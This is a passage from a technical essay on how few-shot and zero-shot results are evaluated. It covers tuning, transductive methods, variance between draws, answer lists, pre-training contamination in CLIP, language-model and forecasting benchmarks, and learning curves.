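A company choosing a model for a task on which it has 500 labelled examples should probably compare models using optimised prompts, as Sadjoli and colleagues do, because it will tune its prompt anyway. Optimising some of their prompts took up to 200 training and 300 validation examples. If such a prompt contains five worked examples, its score measures what the model can do with up to 500 target labels, so calling it "five-shot" would mislead someone who has only five.

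### Learning from unlabelled test items

A system can also learn from unlabelled target data. A transductive method processes many or all of the test items together before answering any of them, whereas an inductive method answers each one separately. In test-time adaptation, a related approach, a model adjusts itself as unlabelled items arrive. Neither transduction nor test-time adaptation changes the number of labelled examples.

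Unlabelled items help because they show where the target's groups lie. Suppose, as in the earlier example of class averages, that each image has an embedding of two numbers, and the only labelled examples are (1, 1) for class A and (5, 4) for class B. A query at (3.5, 3) is closer to B's example, so a one-shot classifier answers B. Now suppose five other unlabelled queries lie at (2.5, 2), (3, 2), (6, 5), (6.5, 5.5) and (7, 6). A transductive version has three steps:

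1. Give every query a provisional label from the nearest example. The queries at (2.5, 2) and (3, 2) go to A, and the other four, including the one at (3.5, 3), go to B.
2. Recompute each class average from its labelled example and its provisional members. A's average moves to about (2.2, 1.7) and B's to (5.6, 4.7).
3. Classify the queries again. The squared distance from (3.5, 3) is now 3.6 to A and 7.3 to B, so its answer changes to A.

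The two-shot classifier in the earlier example also answered A, but this one needed no second label. But if most of the provisional labels are wrong, the averages move in the wrong direction and later answers get worse.

Standard tests can give such methods another advantage. A few-shot episode normally contains the same number of queries from each class, which helps a method that assumes equal groups. A shop's incoming reviews would not be split evenly between favourable and unfavourable.

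The gain from test-time adaptation is hard to measure because it is often mixed up with the gain from tuning. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* cites a re-evaluation by Sheng and colleagues, who tuned competing methods equally and found that most of their gains disappeared. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) identifies one cause in TDA, a method that relied heavily on settings chosen for each dataset, with no clear guidance for choosing them on a new one. Choosing them by score would need target labels, which test-time adaptation is supposed to do without. The paper instead fixes each method's settings once and uses them for every dataset.

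Using unlabelled inputs is legitimate when they will be available in practice. A shop with 10,000 unread reviews can let its program look at all of them before sorting any, but a hospital that has to classify one scan as soon as it arrives can't wait for the rest. A transductive score therefore suits the shop and may overstate performance for the hospital. When transductive scores appear beside inductive ones, they should be clearly marked, and so should the score of a system such as Zero-NatVer, which uses the unlabelled test claims to weight its questions.

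### Lucky draws

The choice of examples also matters for models pre-trained at large scale. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2-small, a vision model pre-trained without labels, on one labelled satellite image per class, and accuracy ranged from below 50% to above 80% depending on which images were drawn. They note that earlier evaluations of pre-trained models typically used one draw, or about three, and gave no error bars.

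Suppose accuracy varies between draws with a standard deviation of 10 points, about the spread between episodes for Prototypical Networks. The standard error is then almost 6 points for an average of three draws and 0.4 points for an average of 600. If two methods really differ by 2 points and each gets its own random draws, each needs about 190 draws before the 95% interval for the difference narrows to 2 points on either side.

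Comparing two methods on the same draws of target examples helps, because a poor draw then usually lowers both scores. Luo and colleagues do this in FewTrans, with 600 tasks from each of ten datasets. They found that most fine-tuning methods for vision models had overlapping confidence intervals, and that differences among the best models pre-trained on ImageNet's standard collection were also too small to distinguish from noise.

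Picking the best of several random draws of target examples is a form of tuning. If scores vary between draws with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of five will on average score about 6 points above the mean, even if all five sets are equally good in expectation. Reporting the best random seed has the same effect. Choosing a set of examples is reasonable in practice, but the shot count should then include the labels used to compare the sets.

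The order of the examples in a prompt is another source of variation, since language models can give different answers when the order changes. Five examples have 120 possible orders, and Perez and colleagues averaged over all of them. Ten examples have about 3.6 million, so for larger sets they sampled 120 orders in which each example appeared equally often in every position. Averaging made the comparison between prompts fairer, but a user's prompt will still have only one order.

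A few-shot result therefore needs a confidence interval for comparing methods and the standard deviation between draws for judging what a single user can expect. Reporting how often the few-shot system did worse than the same model with no examples is also useful, because a user with one draw can't tell whether it is a bad one.

### A shortened list of answers

A classifier's score depends on which classes it can choose from. Xian and colleagues found that the published results for two methods, SSE and ESZSL, on a scene dataset used 10 test classes instead of the standard 72. SSE's accuracy was 74.5% with 10 classes and 54.5% with 72.

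In most early zero-shot tests, the list of possible answers had a more serious omission, because it contained only unseen classes. A program trained on horses and tested on zebras could not answer "horse", even though a user's photographs would include both. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) used test images from both seen and unseen classes and required the system to choose from all of them, a setting called generalised zero-shot learning. The table shows three methods on the set of 50 animals, 40 seen and 10 unseen.

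| Method | Unseen animals, 10 unseen names allowed | Unseen animals, all 50 names allowed | Seen animals, 40 seen names allowed | Seen animals, all 50 names allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 51.1% | 2.4% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| ConSE | 63.7% | 9.5% | 76.9% | 75.9% |
| SynC | 73.4% | 0.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

SynC, which builds a classifier for a new class by combining parts learned from seen ones, was the best of the three in the usual test but the worst when all 50 names were allowed. Its accuracy on unseen animals was then 0.4%, below the 2% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on seen animals hardly changed. The same problem had appeared in 2008 in work by Larochelle and colleagues, and in the brain-scan study by Palatucci and colleagues, where the system rarely picked the new word when the words it had trained on were also available.

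Chao and colleagues attribute the failure to a gap in training. The horse classifier learns to give high scores to horses and low scores to the other seen animals, but it never gets a zebra as a negative example, so it never learns to give zebras a low score. The zebra classifier comes from a description, and training never requires it to outscore the horse classifier on a photograph of a zebra. When both names are on the list, the horse classifier usually gives that photograph the higher score. When the list has only unseen names, the system never has to compare the two.

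#### Calibrated stacking and the seen-unseen curve

Chao and colleagues' remedy, calibrated stacking, subtracts a fixed amount γ from the score of every seen class before picking the highest:

ŷ = the class *c* with the largest *f_c*(*x*) − γ·[*c* is seen]

Here *f_c*(*x*) is the score of class *c* for image *x*, and the bracket is 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. At γ = 0 the scores are compared unchanged. A very large positive γ rules out every seen class, which recreates the older kind of test, and a very large negative γ rules out every unseen class.

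In an invented example of the trade-off, a system scores four photographs of unseen animals and four of seen ones. The best seen score exceeds the best unseen score by 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 for the unseen animals, and by 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.8 for the seen ones. If the top-scoring name within the correct group is always right, the system names an unseen animal correctly when γ is larger than this gap, and a seen animal correctly when γ is smaller.

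| γ | Accuracy on unseen animals | Accuracy on seen animals | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Plotting one accuracy against the other for every γ gives the seen-unseen accuracy curve. The area under it summarises the whole trade-off, and a perfect score is 1. In this example the area is 0.81, because the seen photograph has the larger gap in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one seen and one unseen photograph.

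On the 50 animals, SynC's area was 0.583 with calibrated stacking and 0.424 with the better of two alternatives that first predict whether an image shows a new kind of animal. Calibration corrects a bias towards seen classes but can't make up for a poor description. On a test with 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen ImageNet classes, the area was 0.04 when word vectors described the classes and 0.35 for classifiers trained on labelled images of all 2,000.

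#### The harmonic mean

Xian and colleagues summarise the two accuracies with one number, the harmonic mean:

H = 2 × seen × unseen / (seen + unseen)

The harmonic mean (H) of the accuracies on seen and unseen classes is high only if both are high. On the animals, with the test classes changed to exclude any the pre-trained network had learned, the compatibility method ALE scored 59.9% when it could choose only among unseen classes. When it could choose among all classes, it scored 16.8% on unseen classes and 76.1% on seen ones, which gives H = 27.5%. DAP scored 0.0% and 88.7%, so its H is zero. An ordinary average would put the two methods almost level, at 46.5% and 44.4%, despite DAP's score of 0.0% on unseen classes.

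Without calibration, the harmonic mean can reward a method just because its seen and unseen scores happen to be on similar scales. In the invented example, the same classifier scores 0% or 75% depending on γ. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (Changpinyo, Chao and colleagues, 2018) recommends either calibrating before taking the harmonic mean or using the area under the curve. Choosing γ on the test classes would bring back the tuning problem, but it can be chosen fairly on seen classes that are held out and treated as unseen.

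#### Answer lists in open-vocabulary models

A model such as CLIP is called "open-vocabulary" because it accepts any list of class names. The same text network produces all its classifiers, so at first no class on the list has an advantage from labelled training examples. But someone still has to write the list, and its contents strongly affect the result.

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on 515 images from security cameras, with at least six candidate captions for each, and it chose the right caption 91.8% of the time. They then added a caption that was almost right, such as "parking lot with red car" for a parking lot with a white car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the almost-right caption 40.7% of the time. CLIP's accuracy at naming celebrities from photographs was 59.2% with 100 possible names and 43.3% with 1,000.

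Leaving a suitable label off the list can also do harm. In another test, Radford and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list of labels that included racial and gender categories, animals and words such as "thief". CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine in the crime-related or animal categories. After they added "child" to the list, the figure fell to 4.3%.

The gap between seen and unseen classes returns when someone fine-tunes such a model on a few classes. Evaluations of this kind usually divide a dataset into "base" classes, which supply the labelled examples, and "novel" classes, which supply none. In FewTrans, the novel-class test draws both its images and its possible answers from the novel classes alone, so a bias towards base classes doesn't lower a model's score. Even on this easier test, Luo and colleagues found that all the adaptation methods made for CLIP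 did worse than CLIP without any adaptation. A test that allowed answers from both groups would show whether few-shot training had also biased the model towards the base classes.

### What a claim of n shots should disclose

Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers count validation examples as shots, report every prompt and setting they considered, and run the final test once if possible. They also warn against borrowing settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark, because the labels then help indirectly. Those rules cover tuning, and the other kinds of help need similar ones. If the shop reports that its kettle-review program is "five-shot", it should state:

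- whether the five reviews are per verdict or per prompt, and how many verdicts there are.
- what description the program received, including the instruction, the names of the verdicts and any explanation of them.
- how many other labelled kettle reviews influenced any choice, including the choice of examples. If staff compared 12 prompts on 200 reviews, the total for a five-per-prompt system is 205.
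- which prompts and settings they tried, how they chose among them, and how often they scored the program on the test reviews.
- whether the program used unlabelled kettle reviews, how many it used, and whether it saw the test reviews together or one at a time.
- how many sets of examples, orders and random seeds they tried, with the average, the spread between draws and a confidence interval, and whether competing programs received the same draws.
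- which answers the program could give. If some classes had labelled examples in the source data and others did not, the list should contain both, with separate accuracies for each.
- what the source data contained about kettle reviews, as far as anyone knows.

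## What the pre-training data already contained

The last item on the shop's list is what the source data contained, and it is usually the hardest to supply. The shot count *n* covers only the examples that a learner receives after someone has chosen the target. A language model may have been pre-trained on thousands of kettle reviews with star ratings, and *n* would still be zero, because those reviews belong to the source data. When the source data contains the target, researchers call this contamination.

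The two can overlap in several ways, and a high zero-shot score means something different in each case.

| What the source data share with the target | Example from the shop | What a high score may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | the reviews in the shop's own test, with their verdicts | recall of the answers |
| Classes or concepts | captioned photographs of kettles, when the program has to recognise kettles | ordinary learning from examples |
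| The task | other reviews paired with favourable or unfavourable verdicts | practice at the task |
| The domain | text about kettles without any verdicts | familiarity with the vocabulary |

### Test classes that the image network had already learned

The best-known case of overlapping classes is in Xian and colleagues' comparison of ten zero-shot methods. All ten used the same image features, which came from a network pre-trained on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes. In the usual test on 50 animals, each method was fitted without pictures of the ten test animals. But six of those animals (chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus) are among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which have nearly 1,300 labelled photographs each on average, so the network had learned to recognise them before any zero-shot method started. Xian and colleagues argue that extracting features is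 part of training, and that these tests therefore broke the zero-shot assumption.

They therefore created new test sets without any of the 1,000 classes. The table compares the old and new sets, with the best method in brackets.

| Benchmark | Old test classes also in ImageNet's 1,000 | Best score, old classes | Best score, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6 of 10 | 78.6% (ALE) | 65.6% (SJE) |
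| Birds | 1 of 50 | 55.3% (SJE) | 55.6% (SynC) |
| Scenes | 6 of 72 | 59.1% (ALE and SynC) | 58.1% (ALE) |
| Everyday objects | 7 of 12 | 39.7% (SynC) | 39.8% (DeViSE) |

On the animals, ALE fell from 78.6% to 59.9% and lost first place to SJE. All ten methods scored 9 to 20 points lower on the new animals. On the birds, where the one shared class was the indigo bunting, no method's accuracy changed by more than three points.

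The old and new sets contain different animals, so some of the drop may come from harder classes. The new split also leaves about a fifth fewer training images. Such changes can matter a lot. On the everyday objects, eight of the ten methods scored higher on the new test classes, even though seven of the twelve old ones overlapped with ImageNet. Still, Xian and colleagues found that every method was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the other test classes. They also traced SynC's published score of 62.8% on the scenes to features from a network pre-trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs that shares classes with the test set. With ImageNet features, SynC scored 59.1%.

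### How often the source data show a concept

Anyone can check whether a test's classes appear in ImageNet's list of 1,000. This isn't possible for CLIP, because its source data have no class list and OpenAI has not released the 400 million captioned pictures. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, therefore studied models trained on public collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures, and asked whether the number of pictures of a concept predicts how well a model performs on that concept.

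They took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests of classification, image search and image generation. For a classification test, the concepts are the class names. For the others, they are the nouns in the captions or prompts, so "A man is wearing a hat" supplies "man" and "hat". Counting each concept took three steps:

1. Reduce the words in every caption to their dictionary forms, and list the captions that contain the concept. For a name of several words, such as "tropical kingbird", find the captions that contain each word and keep those that contain all of them.
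2. Run an image-tagging model over the pictures to find those that show the concept.
3. Count the pairs that appear in both lists.

The third step is needed because captions often describe something other than the picture. The caption and the picture shared no concept in 5% of the pairs in the largest collection and 36% of those in a collection from the photo site Flickr.

Across ten CLIP models, each tenfold increase in the number of matching pairs, *m*, went with a roughly constant gain in accuracy:

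accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*m*)

Suppose *b* is 10 points and a model reaches 30% on concepts with 100 pairs. It then reaches 40% on concepts with 1,000 pairs and 50% on those with 10,000. The first ten-point gain takes 900 more pairs and the next takes 9,000. Udandarao and colleagues found the same pattern in the quality of pictures from 24 image generators. They conclude that the reported performance of these models is not zero-shot generalisation, because it depends on the source data containing the test concepts.

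A concept with many pictures is also more likely to have some that closely resemble the test images. To check whether these near-copies explained the trend, Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million pictures, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and analysed a CLIP model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but its relationship with frequency remained. That relationship also held for models trained only on computer-generated pictures and captions.

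This matters most for the rarest concepts. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections, and the same concepts tended to be rare in all of them. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for the most capable models.

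The comparison is between different concepts, so frequency may not be the only cause of the differences in accuracy. Wormsnakes are rare in photographs, but they are also hard to tell from other small snakes. SigLIP's much higher accuracy on car models after training on a larger collection of pictures is more direct evidence that the amount of data matters. The formula describes how accuracy declines as examples become scarce, but it can't predict accuracy for a concept with no pictures at all, since zero has no logarithm.

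### New combinations and new styles

A model could have seen every object in a test image during pre-training without ever having seen them together. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, using the concept counts of Udandarao and colleagues. From two image-search tests, they kept the items whose objects each appeared in the source data but never all in the same image-text pair. CLIP models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones when finding the right picture for a caption, and slightly worse when finding the right caption for a picture.

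The geometric mean of the objects' separate counts predicted success on a new combination. If one object appears in 10,000 image-text pairs and the other in 100, the mean is √(10,000 × 100), or 1,000. Halving either count lowers the mean equally, so plentiful pictures of one object only partly make up for a shortage of the other. This partly answers Udandarao and colleagues. CLIP models need many examples of each object, but can then handle pairings that the source data lack.

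The test probably makes the models look better than they are, for two reasons. It counts an object as present only if the caption mentions it, so a photograph of a dog on a sofa captioned "my dog" doesn't count as showing a dog with a sofa. Some of the "new" combinations may therefore have appeared in training images. The test also doesn't require the model to understand how the objects relate, so a search engine that looked for each object separately and kept the pictures with both would do well.

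The source data can also overlap with the target in style. Researchers had long tested image classifiers trained on photographs with sketches and paintings of the same objects, and CLIP did unusually well on these tests. An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from the source data and found that CLIP still did well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) shows that at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were drawings, paintings and similar images, so the earlier result did not rule out contamination.

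They labelled 19,000 pictures by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from artwork, and used it to extract 57 million photographs from a larger collection. They then trained the same kind of CLIP model on different sets of 57 million pictures and tested it on cleaned test sets.

| Source data (57 million pictures) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on artwork |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
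| 44 million photographs, 13 million pieces of artwork | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the larger collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing artwork from the source data cut accuracy on artwork by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. The proportional drop on artwork was about the same for collections of 4 million to 57 million pictures, which is some reason to expect it at larger sizes. A score of 17.8% is still far better than guessing among hundreds of classes, so some of what the model learned from photographs carried over to artwork. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer pieces of artwork to reach a given accuracy.

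### Comparing tests from before and after the cutoff

Text is harder to search than a list of classes because the same task can appear in many formats. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) distinguish test-data contamination, where the source data include test items with their answers, from task contamination, where the source data include other examples of the task. They call a model zero-shot only if it was trained on no examples of the task, so task contamination alone rules out the label.

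Li and Flanigan's main method relies on dates, because a dataset released after a model's training data was collected should not be in that data. They tested 12 models, from early GPT-3 versions to LLaMA and its descendants, on 16 classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset was released before the model's training data ended, and in the other 56 it was released afterwards. They compared each score with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If 70% of kettle reviews are favourable, always answering "favourable" scores 70%.

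Models beat this baseline far more often on the older datasets. In five of the 56 pairings with newer datasets, the model could produce examples of the task on request, which suggests contamination despite the dates. The model significantly beat the baseline in only one of the other 51 pairings, that of an early GPT-3 version with a set of news sentences.

Li and Flanigan tested for contamination without relying on dates, by asking models to write database queries from a benchmark called Spider without showing them the table or column names. Some outputs matched the original queries exactly, which is very unlikely unless they were in the model's training data. Models with more exact matches also scored higher on the task.

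A search of the data used to fine-tune two LLaMA descendants gave less convincing results. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of one sentiment task, on which it beat LLaMA by 14.6 points. But it beat LLaMA by 24.2 points on another dataset, and its data contained no examples from that one.

Li and Flanigan considered whether newer datasets are simply harder. They had removed tasks known to be difficult for language models, and the accuracy of models fine-tuned on the remaining datasets showed no relation to release year. A later release date does not guarantee that a dataset is uncontaminated. The researchers who built a dataset of central-bank statements had tried it on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and OpenAI may have used their inputs to update its models. Li and Flanigan could not determine by how much contamination raised the scores. All their models date from 2023 or earlier,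 so the failures on newer datasets are weak evidence about today's models.

#### Why a drop after the cutoff proves little

A model can do worse on newer questions without any contamination. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, studied backtests, in which a model forecasts an event as of some past date and the researcher already knows the outcome. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. They then ran the usual check for contamination, comparing earlier questions with later ones. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier questions, relative to a crowd of human forecasters. The largest gap was 0.061 in squared error, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25.

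Zhang and Stadie attribute the gap to recency. Training text covers recent months more densely, and what a model has learned becomes less useful as time passes. For a given set of questions, the observed error is

*m* = *m₀* − *L*

where *m₀* is the error the model would make using only legitimate information, and *L* is the reduction due to leaked outcomes. After the cutoff, *L* is zero. Before it, only *m* is visible. An error of 0.15 could be an honest 0.15, or an honest 0.20 with leakage worth 0.05. Scoring more questions doesn't help, because *m₀* may also change with time. For the same reason, a model that does equally well before and after its cutoff may still have benefited from leakage. Zhang and Stadie cite other work from 2026 in which questions that a language model had written or reworded showed no drop after the cutoff, although the models had been exposed to the material.

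Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly reduce a forecast's error. Suppose leakage moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the truth. The squared error is then (1 − *w*)² of what it was, so leakage has removed *w*(2 − *w*) of it. For example, a model that would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened has a squared error of 0.36. If a partly remembered news story moves the forecast to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, so moving halfway to the truth removes three-quarters of the error. For a given *w*, leakage removes the same share of any error, so it helps most on questions that the model would otherwise have got badly wrong.

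To measure leakage directly, Zhang and Stadie continued training two copies of a language model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including invented news reports about forecasting questions. One model's reports stated the outcomes and the other's omitted them. One report stating the outcome lowered the squared error by about 0.01, and 64 lowered it by 0.063. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had added test questions to a language model's pre-training data. Including a question once raised accuracy by about one point, 16 times by about 21 points and 256 times by 40.

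Detecting leakage in a released model requires outside information, such as a known training cutoff date. Leaked answers should make accuracy drop suddenly at the cutoff, whereas the recency of the problems should change it only gradually. On 1,055 dated programming problems, accuracy dropped at each model's own cutoff, by 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither model had a reliable drop at other dates.

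For forecasting, none of four newer models showed a significant drop at its own cutoff when compared with models from other companies. A closer comparison of GPT-5.5 with archived forecasts from earlier OpenAI models found a significant drop of 0.078, but it used only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The cross-company comparison could miss leakage smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so the other models may also have leakage.

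So the gap between older and newer datasets in Li and Flanigan's results doesn't measure contamination. Recency probably accounts for less of the gap than it would in forecasting, since judging whether one sentence follows from another rarely depends on recent news. Recency also can't explain the exact matches on Spider, in which a model writes column names that it was never shown.

### Leakage in forecasting benchmarks

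Backtests can also leak answers through the way researchers choose questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster that works out that the test is taking place in 2025 and includes only settled questions can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published benchmark, at least 3.8% of the questions had been settled early like this and needed no forecasting. In another, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

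Some benchmarks generate questions from news articles after the event, but news mostly covers things that happened. On one such set of yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers scored over 80%. Limiting a model's search engine to older pages doesn't fully keep out later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the pandemic began.

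Official cutoff dates are also not exact enough for a reliable test. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model in the prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They note that this could have been a good guess, because the visit was already under discussion in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more safely, using only questions settled after the model's release. Even then, a model may have read the betting odds on a question in its training data, and could match human forecasters by copying those odds.

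Pre-trained models that forecast numerical series, such as sales or rainfall, often train on the same public archives that the test series come from. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for such models, distinguishes training on its training portion from exposure to its test portion, and relies on developers to report any overlap. Detecting overlap automatically would require inferring from a model's behaviour whether it had trained on a particular series, which is an unsolved problem for text and harder for numbers. Dropping every affected series for all models would keep scores comparable, but the benchmark would shrink as more developers submitted models.

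The label "zero-shot" therefore depends partly on what developers disclose. *fev-bench* describes the same practice at GIFT-Eval, another benchmark. *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) left the original TimesFM and Lag-Llama out of its main comparison because their own GIFT-Eval entries listed test data leakage. The same model can also be zero-shot on one benchmark but not on another. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), the broader of two versions of a model trained on series from datasets that appear in 23 of GIFT-Eval's 97 test cases, so the paper marks its scores there as not zero-shot. Neither version trained on any of the 98 test cases in a different benchmark, and the paper calls both zero-shot there.

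Studies disagree about how much this kind of overlap helps. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites GIFT-Eval's own experiments as evidence that leakage can strongly inflate scores. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found little effect. They compared daily rain-gauge records from the training files of a model called Chronos with records from the same network and years that were not in those files. All four versions of Chronos did worse on the gauges they had trained on.

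That result probably means the gauges in the training files were harder to predict to begin with, because training on a gauge can't make its rainfall harder to predict. Yang and colleagues therefore also planted copies and near-copies of test series in the training data of six models from four families. Only one family, TimesFM, clearly benefited from both near-copies and blends of test series. A few weeks of rainfall may be much harder to memorise than a sentence, and overlap in series with a more regular pattern could help more. Declared overlap is a reason to flag a score, but not to assume it is badly inflated.

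### Zero-shot as "nothing was adapted"

When researchers can't inspect a model's training data, they can still define "zero-shot" by what they did to the model. Di, Wang and Xie (September 2026) do this in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, which tests general image generators on other visual tasks, such as painting a depth map of a scene or marking an object in white on a black background. They did not fine-tune or otherwise change any model, and gave it only the image and a text prompt. They acknowledge that the generators may still have trained on similar examples, which is impossible to check for closed models.

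Qwen-Edit estimated depth in indoor scenes with an average error of 5.6%, compared with 11.2% to 13.1% for the other generators that could do the task. On driving scenes, it beat even systems built for depth estimation. But its developers had reported that its training included depth-estimation examples. Di and colleagues keep the score, which meets their definition, but treat it as the result of a nearly supervised model rather than as evidence that depth perception emerges from learning to generate images. They add that the closed models may have had similar training.

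To limit the problem, Di and colleagues included unusual domains, asking models to mark objects in Japanese comics (manga) and in paintings. The generators had probably trained on many such pictures, but the researchers argue that very few would have come with the objects already marked. On manga, the overlap between marked and true regions averaged about 56% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and at most 18% for the specialised systems. On paintings, Nano Banana 2 reached 82.5% and the best specialised system 75.5%.

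Di and colleagues could not examine the generators' training sets, so the argument depends on what a typical one is likely to contain. The manga and painting collections are both published, so a developer could have trained on them. If none did, the generator had probably seen manga and perhaps object marking, but not the two together, which resembles the result on new combinations of objects. That is a form of generalisation, though a narrower one than learning a new task. Most other generators did badly on manga. None of the generators could reliably map the direction each surface faces, which Di and colleagues suggest may be partly due to a shortage of training examples for that task.

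A stronger claim is possible when the source data are known. Aw and colleagues' model learned only from video, without labels or captions, so its source data cannot contain worked examples of the tasks it is tested on. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks as the full version, which learned from 34 children. But a child's video will show many household things that also appear in the tests, so the model is zero-shot for the task of outlining objects but not for the objects themselves.

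### When overlap matters

Most kinds of overlap between the pre-training data and the target task are welcome to someone who only wants a useful program. If a language model sorts a shop's kettle reviews well because it has read thousands of them, the shop has no reason to prefer a model that had to work out the task from an instruction alone. Counts of how often each concept appears in the pre-training data can even help the shop predict where a model will fail, since a program that recognises kettles may do badly on a rare brand of samovar.

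Overlap with the test items does matter to the shop, because next week's reviews will not be in the source data. A program that has memorised the test items will score higher on them than it does in use. Likewise, in forecasting, a leaked outcome can raise a backtest score but can't help predict an event that hasn't happened yet.

Every kind of overlap matters when the claim is about generalisation, because the model is supposed to be handling something new. CLIP's score on ImageNet is good evidence that it can recognise familiar things in new photographs, but weak evidence that it can recognise an animal it has only read about. Anyone who makes the stronger claim has to say what was new and how they know, whether from release dates, a search of the source data or an experiment that removes the target before training. Calling a good score "zero-shot" in the operational sense rules out only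 that it came from adapting the model to the test after pre-training.

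## How much a target example is worth

A zero-shot or five-shot score is one point on a curve of a learner's error on the target task against *n*, the number of target examples it has received. The curve starts at the zero-shot error, and its initial slope shows how much the first few examples help. Two learners' curves can cross, so a ranking at one value of *n* may not hold at another.

### Curves that cross

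Suppose the shop can either adapt its camera-review program to kettle reviews or train a new program from scratch. In this invented example, the adapted program starts with a much lower error, but it never fully stops treating "sharp" as praise, so its error can't fall below 15%. The new program starts at chance, but its error can fall to 5%.

| Labelled kettle reviews | Error, adapted program | Error, new program | Reviews the new program needs to match the adapted one | Reviews saved by adapting |
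|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 22.5% | 41.0% | 63 | 53 |
| 40 | 18.0% | 27.5% | 98 | 58 |
| 120 | 16.2% | 16.3% | 121 | 1 |
| 360 | 15.4% | 9.5% | 133 | −227 |

The adapted program would do about 20 points better than the new one in a zero-shot or ten-shot test, but the new one would do 6 points better in a 360-shot test. The adapted program also gains less from later reviews. Each of the first ten removes 0.75 points of error on average, and each of the next thirty removes 0.15.

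The gap between two curves can be measured vertically, as the difference in error at the same *n*, or horizontally, as the difference in *n* at the same error. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measure it vertically, subtracting accuracy without pre-training from accuracy with it, so a result below zero is negative transfer. In the table, the same source data give positive transfer at 40 reviews and negative transfer at 360, so a claim of negative transfer is incomplete without a value of *n*.

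The last two columns give the horizontal gap, measured in target examples. This gap is easier to interpret because the shop knows what it costs to label a review. But it depends on the learner chosen for comparison, and it becomes unreliable where that learner's curve is nearly flat, since a tiny difference in error can then correspond to thousands of examples.

### What CLIP's class names are worth

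Radford and colleagues used a horizontal measure for CLIP. They estimated how many labelled images per class a classifier trained on CLIP's image features would need to match the accuracy of the classifier CLIP builds from class names. For each dataset they trained classifiers on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 images per class where possible, and on the full training set, then interpolated between the results with the number of images on a logarithmic scale. For example, if four images per class give 60% and eight give 70%, a zero-shot score of 65% is worth about 5.7 images per class.

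Across datasets, the class names were worth a median of 5.4 labelled images per class and a mean of 20.8. The values ranged from less than one, on flowers and satellite images, to 184. On ImageNet, the class names were worth 16 images per class, or 16,000 in all. A fifth of the datasets needed many labelled images, which pulled up the mean, so it is a poor guide to any particular task.

Both classifiers use CLIP's features, so these numbers measure only the value of the class names, not what pre-training contributed to the features. Zero-shot CLIP compared more favorably with classifiers trained on other models' features, roughly matching the best 16-shot one on average over 20 datasets.

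A classifier given no examples can beat one trained on a labelled image of each class. Radford and colleagues point out that one photograph usually contains several things and doesn't show which of them the label refers to, while a name specifies the concept directly. Their trained classifiers never received the names, so moving from zero-shot to one-shot replaced one kind of information with another. They also tried combining the two by penalising the trained weights for moving away from the ones computed from names, but tuning often led to a penalty so strong that the examples had no effect. Mrabah and colleagues later had more success by fine-tuning CLIP itself.

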